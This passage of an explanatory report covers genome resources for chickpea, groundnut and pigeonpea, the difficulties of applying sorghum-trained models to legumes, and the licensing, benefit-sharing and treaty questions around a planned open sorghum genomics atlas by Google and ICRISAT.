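Wild chickpeas are another possible source of useful genes. *A panomics-driven framework for the improvement of major food legume crops* describes a pangenome based on eight wild species, in which only 14,748 of 24,827 gene families appeared in every genome.

A facility that opened in New Delhi in September 2026 may provide more trait data. IANS's *New SPROUT facility to strengthen genomics-led crop improvement* (2026) reports that the facility will measure plants under controlled conditions in any season, with a major focus on chickpea. This could help researchers compare how lines respond to a particular stress, but breeders would still need field trials to measure yield.

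### Groundnut

Groundnut has the best reference genomes of the three. *Telomere-to-telomere genome assemblies and population resequencing of diploid and allotetraploid peanut varieties* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents gap-free genomes of four cultivated groundnuts and the crop's two wild ancestors. The team also sequenced 521 accessions at an average depth of about 17× and found 101 million single-letter variants. The trait data include oil content, seed size and weight, and how fast the kernels dry.

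Groundnut is nevertheless harder to work with than chickpea. Its two wild ancestors crossed less than 10,000 years ago, and the crop kept a nearly complete set of chromosomes from each. *Advances in Tissue Culture-Free Genetic Engineering and Genome Editing of Peanut* reports that one set, called A, has 1.2 billion DNA letters and the other, called B, has 1.5 billion. Most genes therefore have an A copy and a B copy, and the two are about 98% identical (Lamon, Abernathy and colleagues, 2025, *Surprisingly frequent chromosomal instability in cultivated peanut*).

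A 150-letter read from a gene contains three differences between A and B on average. If the differences were scattered at random, about 5% of reads would contain none (0.98^150). In practice they cluster, so A and B are much harder to tell apart in some stretches than in others.

Suppose that the two copies of a gene are identical over 1,000 letters. A breeder has an inbred line with a mutation in the middle of this stretch, where the B copy has changed from C to T. A laboratory gets 20 reads from each copy at that position. Nothing in the reads shows which copy they came from, so the software places them at random:

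| | Reads that truly come from it | Reads the software places there (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | 20 with C | 10 with C, 10 with T |
| B copy | 20 with T | 10 with C, 10 with T |

The software now reports that the plant has inherited two versions of both copies, when it has only C in the A copy and only T in the B copy. If the mutation is useful, the breeder can't tell which chromosome to follow in the offspring.

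Long reads largely solve this. A read of 15,000 letters would contain about 300 differences even if A and B were 98% identical throughout, and the DNA between genes differs much more. But long reads for thousands of accessions would be expensive. Short RNA reads have the same problem. If software assigns them to the wrong copy, a sequence-to-function model will be trained on faulty measurements of gene activity.

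The two sets of chromosomes also sometimes exchange segments, which can leave a plant with, say, three B copies of a gene and one A copy. To find out how often large changes still happen, Lamon's team grew seven generations of groundnut from a single plant, in a greenhouse without pollinating insects. Three of 233 plants had a new large-scale change. One had lost the end of a B chromosome, and its descendants had narrower pods and lighter seeds. Anyone building an atlas would need to check for such changes instead of assuming that a plant has two copies of each gene from each set. A few of the seeds a breeder orders may also differ from the sequenced plant.

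### Pigeonpea

On 4 August 2026, the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR) announced a complete genome of the pigeonpea variety Asha. Mukherjee (2026), in *ICAR develops India's first complete pigeonpea genome to aid pulse breeding*, calls pigeonpea India's second most important pulse. The assembly has 752.65 million letters and 36,557 genes, and includes the centre and both ends of all 11 chromosomes, according to Food Online's *ICAR's Genome Breakthrough Paves Way For Better Pigeonpea Varieties*.

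The sequence itself was not new in August. The database record from the Indian genome project, AKI-PGI (2025), is dated 12 August 2025. Singh, Rani and colleagues mentioned the sequence's public release that October in *Genetic and genomic resources for accelerating marker-assisted ideotype breeding in pigeonpea*. ICAR gives a release date of 20 April 2026, which may refer to the version with annotated genes.

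The new assembly is a big improvement on ICRISAT's 2012 draft, which had about 606 million letters. It may still lack some repetitive DNA, since laboratory estimates of the genome's size range from 807 to 880 million letters. Genome size may also differ between varieties. *Chromosome-scale reference genome of an ancient landrace* reports 813.54 million letters for the Chinese landrace D30. Singh and colleagues note that D30 groups closer to wild species than to cultivated pigeonpeas, so Asha is probably the better reference for Indian breeders.

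Researchers have sequenced far fewer pigeonpeas than chickpeas. The 292 accessions described in *Celebrating Professor Rajeev K. Varshney's transformative research odyssey* include wild species and yielded 17.2 million variants. An existing pangenome covers 89 lines but is based on the 2012 draft genome. *Functional Genomics* reports that 7,445 of the pangenome's genes were missing from some lines. Realigning the old reads to the new reference could be the fellow's first job, since it would need no new sequencing.

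Pigeonpea has patchier trait data than chickpea. ICRISAT has a core collection of 1,290 accessions and a mini-core of 146, chosen using 34 traits. Researchers have also identified lines that tolerate drought, cold, salt or waterlogging, but Singh and colleagues say that breeders have done little to confirm or use them. Breeders do not yet routinely use DNA markers to select pigeonpea plants. In the D30 study, researchers found 28 links between markers and six traits, which is little information for a prediction model.

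Pigeonpea also breeds true less reliably than sorghum or chickpea, because insects cross-pollinate 25–30% of the crop. Unless a genebank keeps insects away, an atlas would have to record variant frequencies within each accession or start from lines that breeders have purified.

A sample limited to cultivated pigeonpea could miss resistance to pod borers, caterpillars that damage the pods. Farmers surveyed in two Indian states gave priority to this trait, but no pigeonpea variety is fully resistant. Some wild relatives are more resistant, and ICRISAT has 555 wild accessions. Many of these don't cross easily with the crop, so a ranking of parents would need to include whether each cross is likely to produce seed.

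### What would transfer from sorghum

Methods for choosing a diverse sample should transfer easily, and so should the software for assembling genomes and finding variants, apart from the extra checks that groundnut needs. Genomic prediction uses the same equations in any crop, but a variant that raises yield in sorghum usually has no exact counterpart in chickpea, so researchers have to estimate the marker effects again from chickpeas grown in the field.

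ICRISAT's legume breeders may be better placed than its sorghum breeders to use the predictions. The institute already has rapid breeding methods for chickpea and pigeonpea, according to Farmers Review Africa's *Dryland farmers to benefit from climate-resilient crops under new ICRISAT partnership*. It plans to add genomic prediction for its dryland crops generally.

Models that read DNA are harder to transfer. Grasses and legumes last shared an ancestor more than 100 million years ago. They still have many related genes. Bian's team picked out *AhGSA1* as a candidate gene for groundnut seed size partly because a similar gene increases grain size in rice. But a gene can keep its function while the DNA that controls it changes. A model trained only on sorghum tissues would also have no measurements from legume pods or root nodules, where bacteria supply the plant with nitrogen.

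The test of gene activity by Zhai and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy a model might lose. Their *Arabidopsis* model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when they applied it to maize. *Arabidopsis* belongs to the same broad group of flowering plants as legumes, and maize is a grass like sorghum, so they applied the model across the same evolutionary divide in the opposite direction. They did not test a legume, so the loss from sorghum to chickpea could be larger or smaller.

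A language model trained on many flowering plants should work better on these crops than one trained on sorghum alone. The fellow would probably need to retrain a model on legume RNA to predict gene activity. Chickpea would be the easiest crop to start with because it has no second set of chromosomes to complicate the measurements.

Groundnut could provide some of the tests. Bian's team found that accessions with one version of the gene *AhWRI1* averaged 54.1% oil, against 48.4% for the other version. One of the differences between the versions is a single letter in the promoter. In a reporter assay, the promoter with a C was more active than the one with an A, and in yeast the change to A stopped a regulatory protein from binding. A model that works on legume regulatory DNA should therefore predict more activity with the C.

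*AhGSA1* offers a similar test, because a small insertion or deletion in its promoter changes the promoter's activity. Accessions with the more active version had much heavier seeds (846 grams per thousand, against 491). Much of that gap may come from other genes, since the less active version occurs only in a subspecies that has small seeds anyway. The reporter result is therefore a better test of a model than seed weight. Random guessing would get the direction of both effects right a quarter of the time, so the fellow would need dozens of such variants to tell whether a model trained on grasses is reliable in legumes.

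## Who may use the atlas, and who stands to gain?

The atlas can help only breeders who are able to get its predictions and act on them. Google has promised breeders and researchers worldwide open access, but coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no licence. Separate rules apply to the seed that breeders would order, and governments are still arguing about whether anyone should pay for using the DNA data.

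### Four kinds of "open"

An atlas can be open in four ways. People may be free to look up its predictions, download the data behind them, run the model on DNA sequences they supply, or do any of these things for profit.

A breeder who only wants to know whether two accessions would make a good cross can just look up the predictions. A breeder in Mali who wants to combine the DNA data with local field trials needs to download the data, because marker effects estimated in India may be wrong there. Anyone who has sequenced a landrace that isn't in the atlas needs the model. A seed company needs permission for commercial use.

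Google's terms for its human AlphaGenome Atlas show how the company has handled these questions before:

| Use | AlphaGenome Atlas | Sorghum atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Look up predictions | Free website for non-commercial use | Open access promised |
| Get the data in bulk | Programming interface; no full download mentioned | Not announced |
| Run the model | Free for academic use | Not announced |
| Use it commercially | Model available on Google Cloud, atlas to follow "soon" | Not announced |

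On the same terms, universities and genebanks would get most of what they need from the sorghum atlas for free. But "non-commercial" is hard to define in plant breeding. A state university in India may license its new variety to seed companies, and a farmers' cooperative in Mali may sell hybrid seed at a small profit. If the licence didn't specify whether these count as commercial, cautious public breeders might avoid the atlas, while a large company could pay for access.

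Google and its partners also use "open-access" to describe raw data. In the Wellcome Sanger Institute's announcement of a genomics consortium, Google DeepMind's Anna Koivuniemi says that Google.org is supporting "open-access data foundations" for biological AI. SorghumBase already offers breeders both bulk sorghum data and pages to browse, so an atlas with only a search page would be less open than SorghumBase.

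### What a breeder owes for the seed

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, sets the terms on which ICRISAT shares its seed. Countries adopted it in 2001, and it now has 155 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). The treaty created a shared pool, the Multilateral System, from which breeders can get seed without negotiating with each country of origin. The pool covers 29 forage species and 35 groups of crops, including sorghum, chickpea and pigeonpea. Groundnut isn't included, but CGIAR centres supply it on the same terms.

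ICRISAT holds its collection in trust under an agreement with the treaty's governing body. It has to supply seed for research, breeding and training in food and agriculture, for no more than a small handling fee. The treaty excludes industrial uses other than food and feed, so the companies that breed sorghum only for bioenergy can't rely on it to get seed.

Everyone who receives seed accepts the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, a contract with the same terms worldwide. Recipients may not claim rights over the seed, in the form they received it, that would stop others from getting it through the system. They may breed a new variety from it and sell that. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes two ways of paying:

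- 0.77% of gross sales of products that contain the material, if the seller restricts others from using them for research and breeding.
- 0.5% of gross sales of everything the recipient sells from that crop, whether or not it contains the material or is restricted.

Suppose a company sells $10 million of sorghum seed a year, including $2 million from a new variety with an ICRISAT landrace among its ancestors. If the company patents the variety and stops others from breeding with it, the first option costs

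0.77% × $2 million = $15,400 a year.

The second costs

0.5% × $10 million = $50,000 a year.

The second option is cheaper only if restricted varieties with treaty material make up more than about 65% of the company's sorghum sales (0.5/0.77). Under the first option, the company owes nothing for a variety that other breeders are free to use. Ordinary plant breeders' rights usually allow that use, so a company can protect its variety from copying without owing a payment.

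The system has distributed a lot of seed but raised little money from users. It has supplied more than 6.7 million samples under 112,000 agreements, according to an Indian think tank's factsheet in Down To Earth's *Digital genetics threatens seed sovereignty and farmers' rights, UN rapporteur cautions* (2025). The treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund is supposed to return some of the proceeds to farmers, mainly in developing countries, and its latest round supports 28 projects with $11 million. But Spain, speaking for the European countries at the treaty's 2025 meeting, noted that only 2% of contributions to the fund were mandatory payments from users. Most of the rest is voluntary, so the fund depends mainly on donors.

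### When a company needs only the DNA

These payment rules apply to people who receive seed. But a company can obtain genetic sequence data, which negotiators call digital sequence information, without receiving any seed.

A company could, for example, learn from a public database that sorghum without a working *LGS1* gene resists *Striga*, use gene editing to disable the gene in its own line, and sell the result. It would owe nothing to the treaty's fund because it would not have requested a landrace from ICRISAT or signed a transfer agreement. It could also use the atlas to look for useful alleles in seed it already has.

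DNA data are a poor substitute for seed when breeding for yield or drought resistance, which depend on many genes. A company can't easily edit hundreds of small-effect variants into a line, especially when nobody knows which ones matter. It would still have to order the landrace and make the cross, and the seed would come with the transfer agreement. An atlas that helps breeders choose parents could therefore increase demand for ICRISAT's seed, although one that identified single variants with large effects would be more likely to let companies do without the seed.

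Negotiators have not agreed on what "digital sequence information" covers. Licks Attorneys' *Digital Sequence Information, Benefit-sharing, And IP* (2026) notes that the term usually means DNA and RNA sequences, but that some discussions extend it to proteins and other biological data. The atlas could contain DNA sequences, model predictions and field measurements, so a payment rule that covered only the sequences might miss the part most valuable to a breeder.

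Michael Fakhri, the UN special rapporteur on the right to food, warned before the 2025 treaty meeting that such data could undermine the treaty's mandate. Critics such as Fakhri fear that companies will find useful traits in the data, patent them and make it harder for farmers to save, exchange and sell seed. Ramakrishnan and Rao argue in *"Open" Databases Undermine Access and Benefit Sharing* that if anyone can download a sequence anonymously, the country that supplied the plant has no easy way to claim a share of the resulting benefits.

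Supporters of open data reply that controlling each sequence would damage research. A scientist comparing 2,000 sorghums would need to check the terms for each one, and Licks Attorneys calls a separate legal agreement for every sequence impractical. Database managers and scientists also point to benefits other than money, such as training and joint research. At the 2026 biodiversity summit, they urged governments not to interfere with the rules for running databases, according to Kreiken's *Terugblik CGN-deelname aan VN-biodiversiteitstop (COP17)*, an account from the Dutch national genebank.

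Under a subscription, a company would pay a share of its sales every year, whatever seed or data it had used. The databases could stay open, and nobody would have to prove which sequence led to which variety. Negotiators have tried versions of this idea under the Plant Treaty and the UN biodiversity convention, so far with little success.

### The failed treaty talks

Governments began trying in 2013 to increase payments under the Plant Treaty. By the time its governing body met in Lima in November 2025, the main disputes were over sequence data, the list of crops and how users should pay.

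Most developing countries wanted subscription to be the only option. Many developed countries wanted users to be able to pay for single samples as well, and didn't want the transfer agreement to cover sequence data while the term was undefined. Most developing countries also resisted extending the system to all food crops, because they wanted to keep control over access to their own plants.

On the last evening, the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, proposed that countries adopt a revised transfer agreement and settle the payment rates at the next meeting. Under his proposal, subscription payments could count as payment for using sequence data. Switzerland, the United States, Germany, South Korea and several others supported the plan. India, speaking for Asia's developing countries, Latin America and the Near East, opposed it. India objected to the terms on payment, sequence data and confidentiality,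 and to receiving a complicated text so late and only in English. African countries also refused to adopt it.

The meeting ended without a deal, and the old agreement remains in force. The meeting report records the chair's text only as a proposal. Negotiators can return to the subject at the next session, in 2027, but the United States said it had no mandate to continue the process if the meeting didn't adopt the new agreement.

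Accounts of the failure differ. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025), in *Seed Treaty*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, say that the compromise clearly favoured developed countries. IPC for Food Sovereignty's *Last minute attempt to hijack the ITPGRFA ends up in spectacular flop* (2025) makes a similar complaint on behalf of small farmers' organisations, and stresses that delegates had little time to read the text. The trade magazine Seed World, in *Is Multilateralism Dead?*, regrets the failure and says the world urgently needed a deal.

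Both reactions make sense, because the failure leaves in place a system that neither side likes. Companies must still track which varieties contain treaty material, and developing countries still receive no mandatory payments for sequence data. If the atlas is released before the rules change, the transfer agreement's payment terms won't cover its DNA data unless the partners add terms of their own.

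### The nearly empty Cali Fund

In 2024, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to set up the Cali Fund, a separate fund for sequence data. They asked large companies in industries that use such data, including plant breeding, to contribute 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

The rates apply to a company's entire revenue or profit. A seed firm with $500 million in revenue and $40 million in profit would pay $500,000 based on revenue or $400,000 based on profit, even if sorghum were a tiny part of its business. According to Kreiken, some industries consider the rates out of proportion to their use of the data. Companies also want more legal certainty before they pay, and payment is voluntary.

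By 10 November 2026 the fund had received $10,588, all from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). The original hope was for about $1 billion a year. A London School of Economics study from June 2026 identified 21,690 potential contributors, who could pay about $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. Another estimate, which allowed for uneven participation and use, was $929 million. The sums are therefore plausible if companies have to pay, but the first two years suggest that very few will do so voluntarily.

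The October 2026 summit in Yerevan, Armenia, did little to change this. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports that countries kept the suggested rates and put off many other decisions. The next summit will be in Quito in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

The fund's steering committee can meanwhile issue certificates to companies that pay at the suggested rates. These might ease some of the industry's worries, but countries have not yet decided what legal protection a certificate gives. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would also allow some spending before countries agree on a permanent formula, provided that the fund reaches $150 million, about 14,000 times what it had received by 10 November.

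It is also unclear whether a company using sorghum data should pay into the Cali Fund. Some observers told Down To Earth that applying the fund to crops already in the Plant Treaty would weaken the treaty. In Lima, some governments wanted the two systems to fit together so that nobody paid twice, but at present a company that uses only sorghum DNA data is more likely to pay into neither.

Only 16% of sequences in the main public databases include a country of origin, according to a 2024 study for the biodiversity convention, cited by Asianet Newsable. ICRISAT has origin records for most of its sorghum, though some are wrong. If the atlas partners labelled every genome with its accession number and recorded origin, a later payment system could credit countries for their landraces. Labelling would cost very little compared with sequencing the plants, but it wouldn't by itself show who had downloaded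 the data or oblige anyone to pay.

### Indian law

India's Biological Diversity Act of 2002 further complicates access, because ICRISAT is in India and many of its landraces come from there. The act requires foreigners and foreign-controlled companies to get approval from the National Biodiversity Authority before using Indian biological resources for research or commerce. It also restricts the transfer of research results abroad. In 2014, however, the government exempted Plant Treaty crops used for research, breeding and training in food and agriculture. A foreign breeder can therefore normally get an Indian sorghum landrace under the treaty's terms.

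For patents, however, the act requires approval if the invention draws on research or information about a biological resource from India. "Information" could include DNA data, so the law may apply to a company that never asked for the seed. The authority's 2025 benefit-sharing regulations also deal with digital sequence information. These rules would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that combines data from hundreds of landraces, only some of them Indian, and sells its seed outside India.

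The partners have not said how these rules will affect the atlas. A breeder who downloads an Indian landrace's genome will need to know whether Google and ICRISAT have already obtained any required permission or whether some duties pass to the user.

### Would small programmes or large companies gain more?

Supporters of open data expect small public breeding programmes to gain most, because they can't afford to sequence thousands of plants themselves. Critics expect large companies to gain more, because they have the computers, breeders and fields to exploit the data. The two sides may disagree partly because they measure gain differently.

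Take an invented company that can test 100 crosses a year and a public programme that can test five. Without the atlas, 5% of crosses produce useful lines. With it, both choose better parents and the share rises to 25%:

| | Company | Public programme |
|---|---|---|
| Useful crosses expected without the atlas | 5 | 0.25 |
| Useful crosses expected with the atlas | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of at least one without the atlas | 99% | 23% |
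| Chance of at least one with the atlas | Nearly 100% | 76% |

The company gains 20 useful crosses and the public programme gains one, so the critics are right that the company gains more in total. But the public programme goes from probably failing each year to probably succeeding, while the company would have succeeded anyway. This example assumes that the atlas works equally well for both. If the atlas's trait data came mostly from research stations in a few regions, a programme elsewhere would gain less.

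There is little direct evidence about who uses open crop data. The three linked international sequence databases record 34 million downloads a year, but that figure doesn't distinguish seed companies from students or show whether anyone used the data to breed a variety. The rice project that used public DNA data to choose parents for trials on smallholder farms shows that public researchers can benefit, but not how much companies gained from the same data.

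The form of the atlas will affect who benefits most. Ready-made predictions on a website would save a small programme from having to compute them. Raw sequences would be more useful to a company with its own data scientists. A public programme may also need help interpreting the results, and ICRISAT's course for 18 African and Asian scientists is a small start. NDTV Profit reports that the atlas project will also build local research capacity, but does not report how many people it will train or where. CGIAR wants all its centres and their partners to use the finished tool from a separate trait-measuring project that Google supports.

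Training can't provide land for field trials or a supply of seed. In Mali, public breeders produced better sorghum hybrids, but the seed reached few farmers. Companies may be better at producing and selling seed, but they have little reason to serve farmers who mostly save and share their own. For those farmers, the benefits will depend largely on public programmes and local seed producers.

Commercial demand for this kind of tool already exists. Heritable Agriculture, a company that came out of Google's experimental laboratory X, applies machine learning to plant breeding, though coverage of the atlas doesn't connect it to the project. If the licence allows commercial use, Heritable and its competitors could combine the sorghum data with their own and sell the resulting predictions or varieties. Others could still use the atlas, and some farmers might get better seed. The greater risk to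 other breeders is that a company patents a trait it found with the atlas. Publishing a variant together with its likely effect can make that harder, because patent offices require inventions to be new. A company might still patent a particular edited plant or a way of making it.

Aryan and The New Indian Express report only what the partners have said about the atlas, with no comment from farmers' organisations or independent breeders. The objections described here concern open sequence data in general. The farmers and breeders the team is consulting can still raise licensing before the data are public. Google and ICRISAT could add restrictions later, but they couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.
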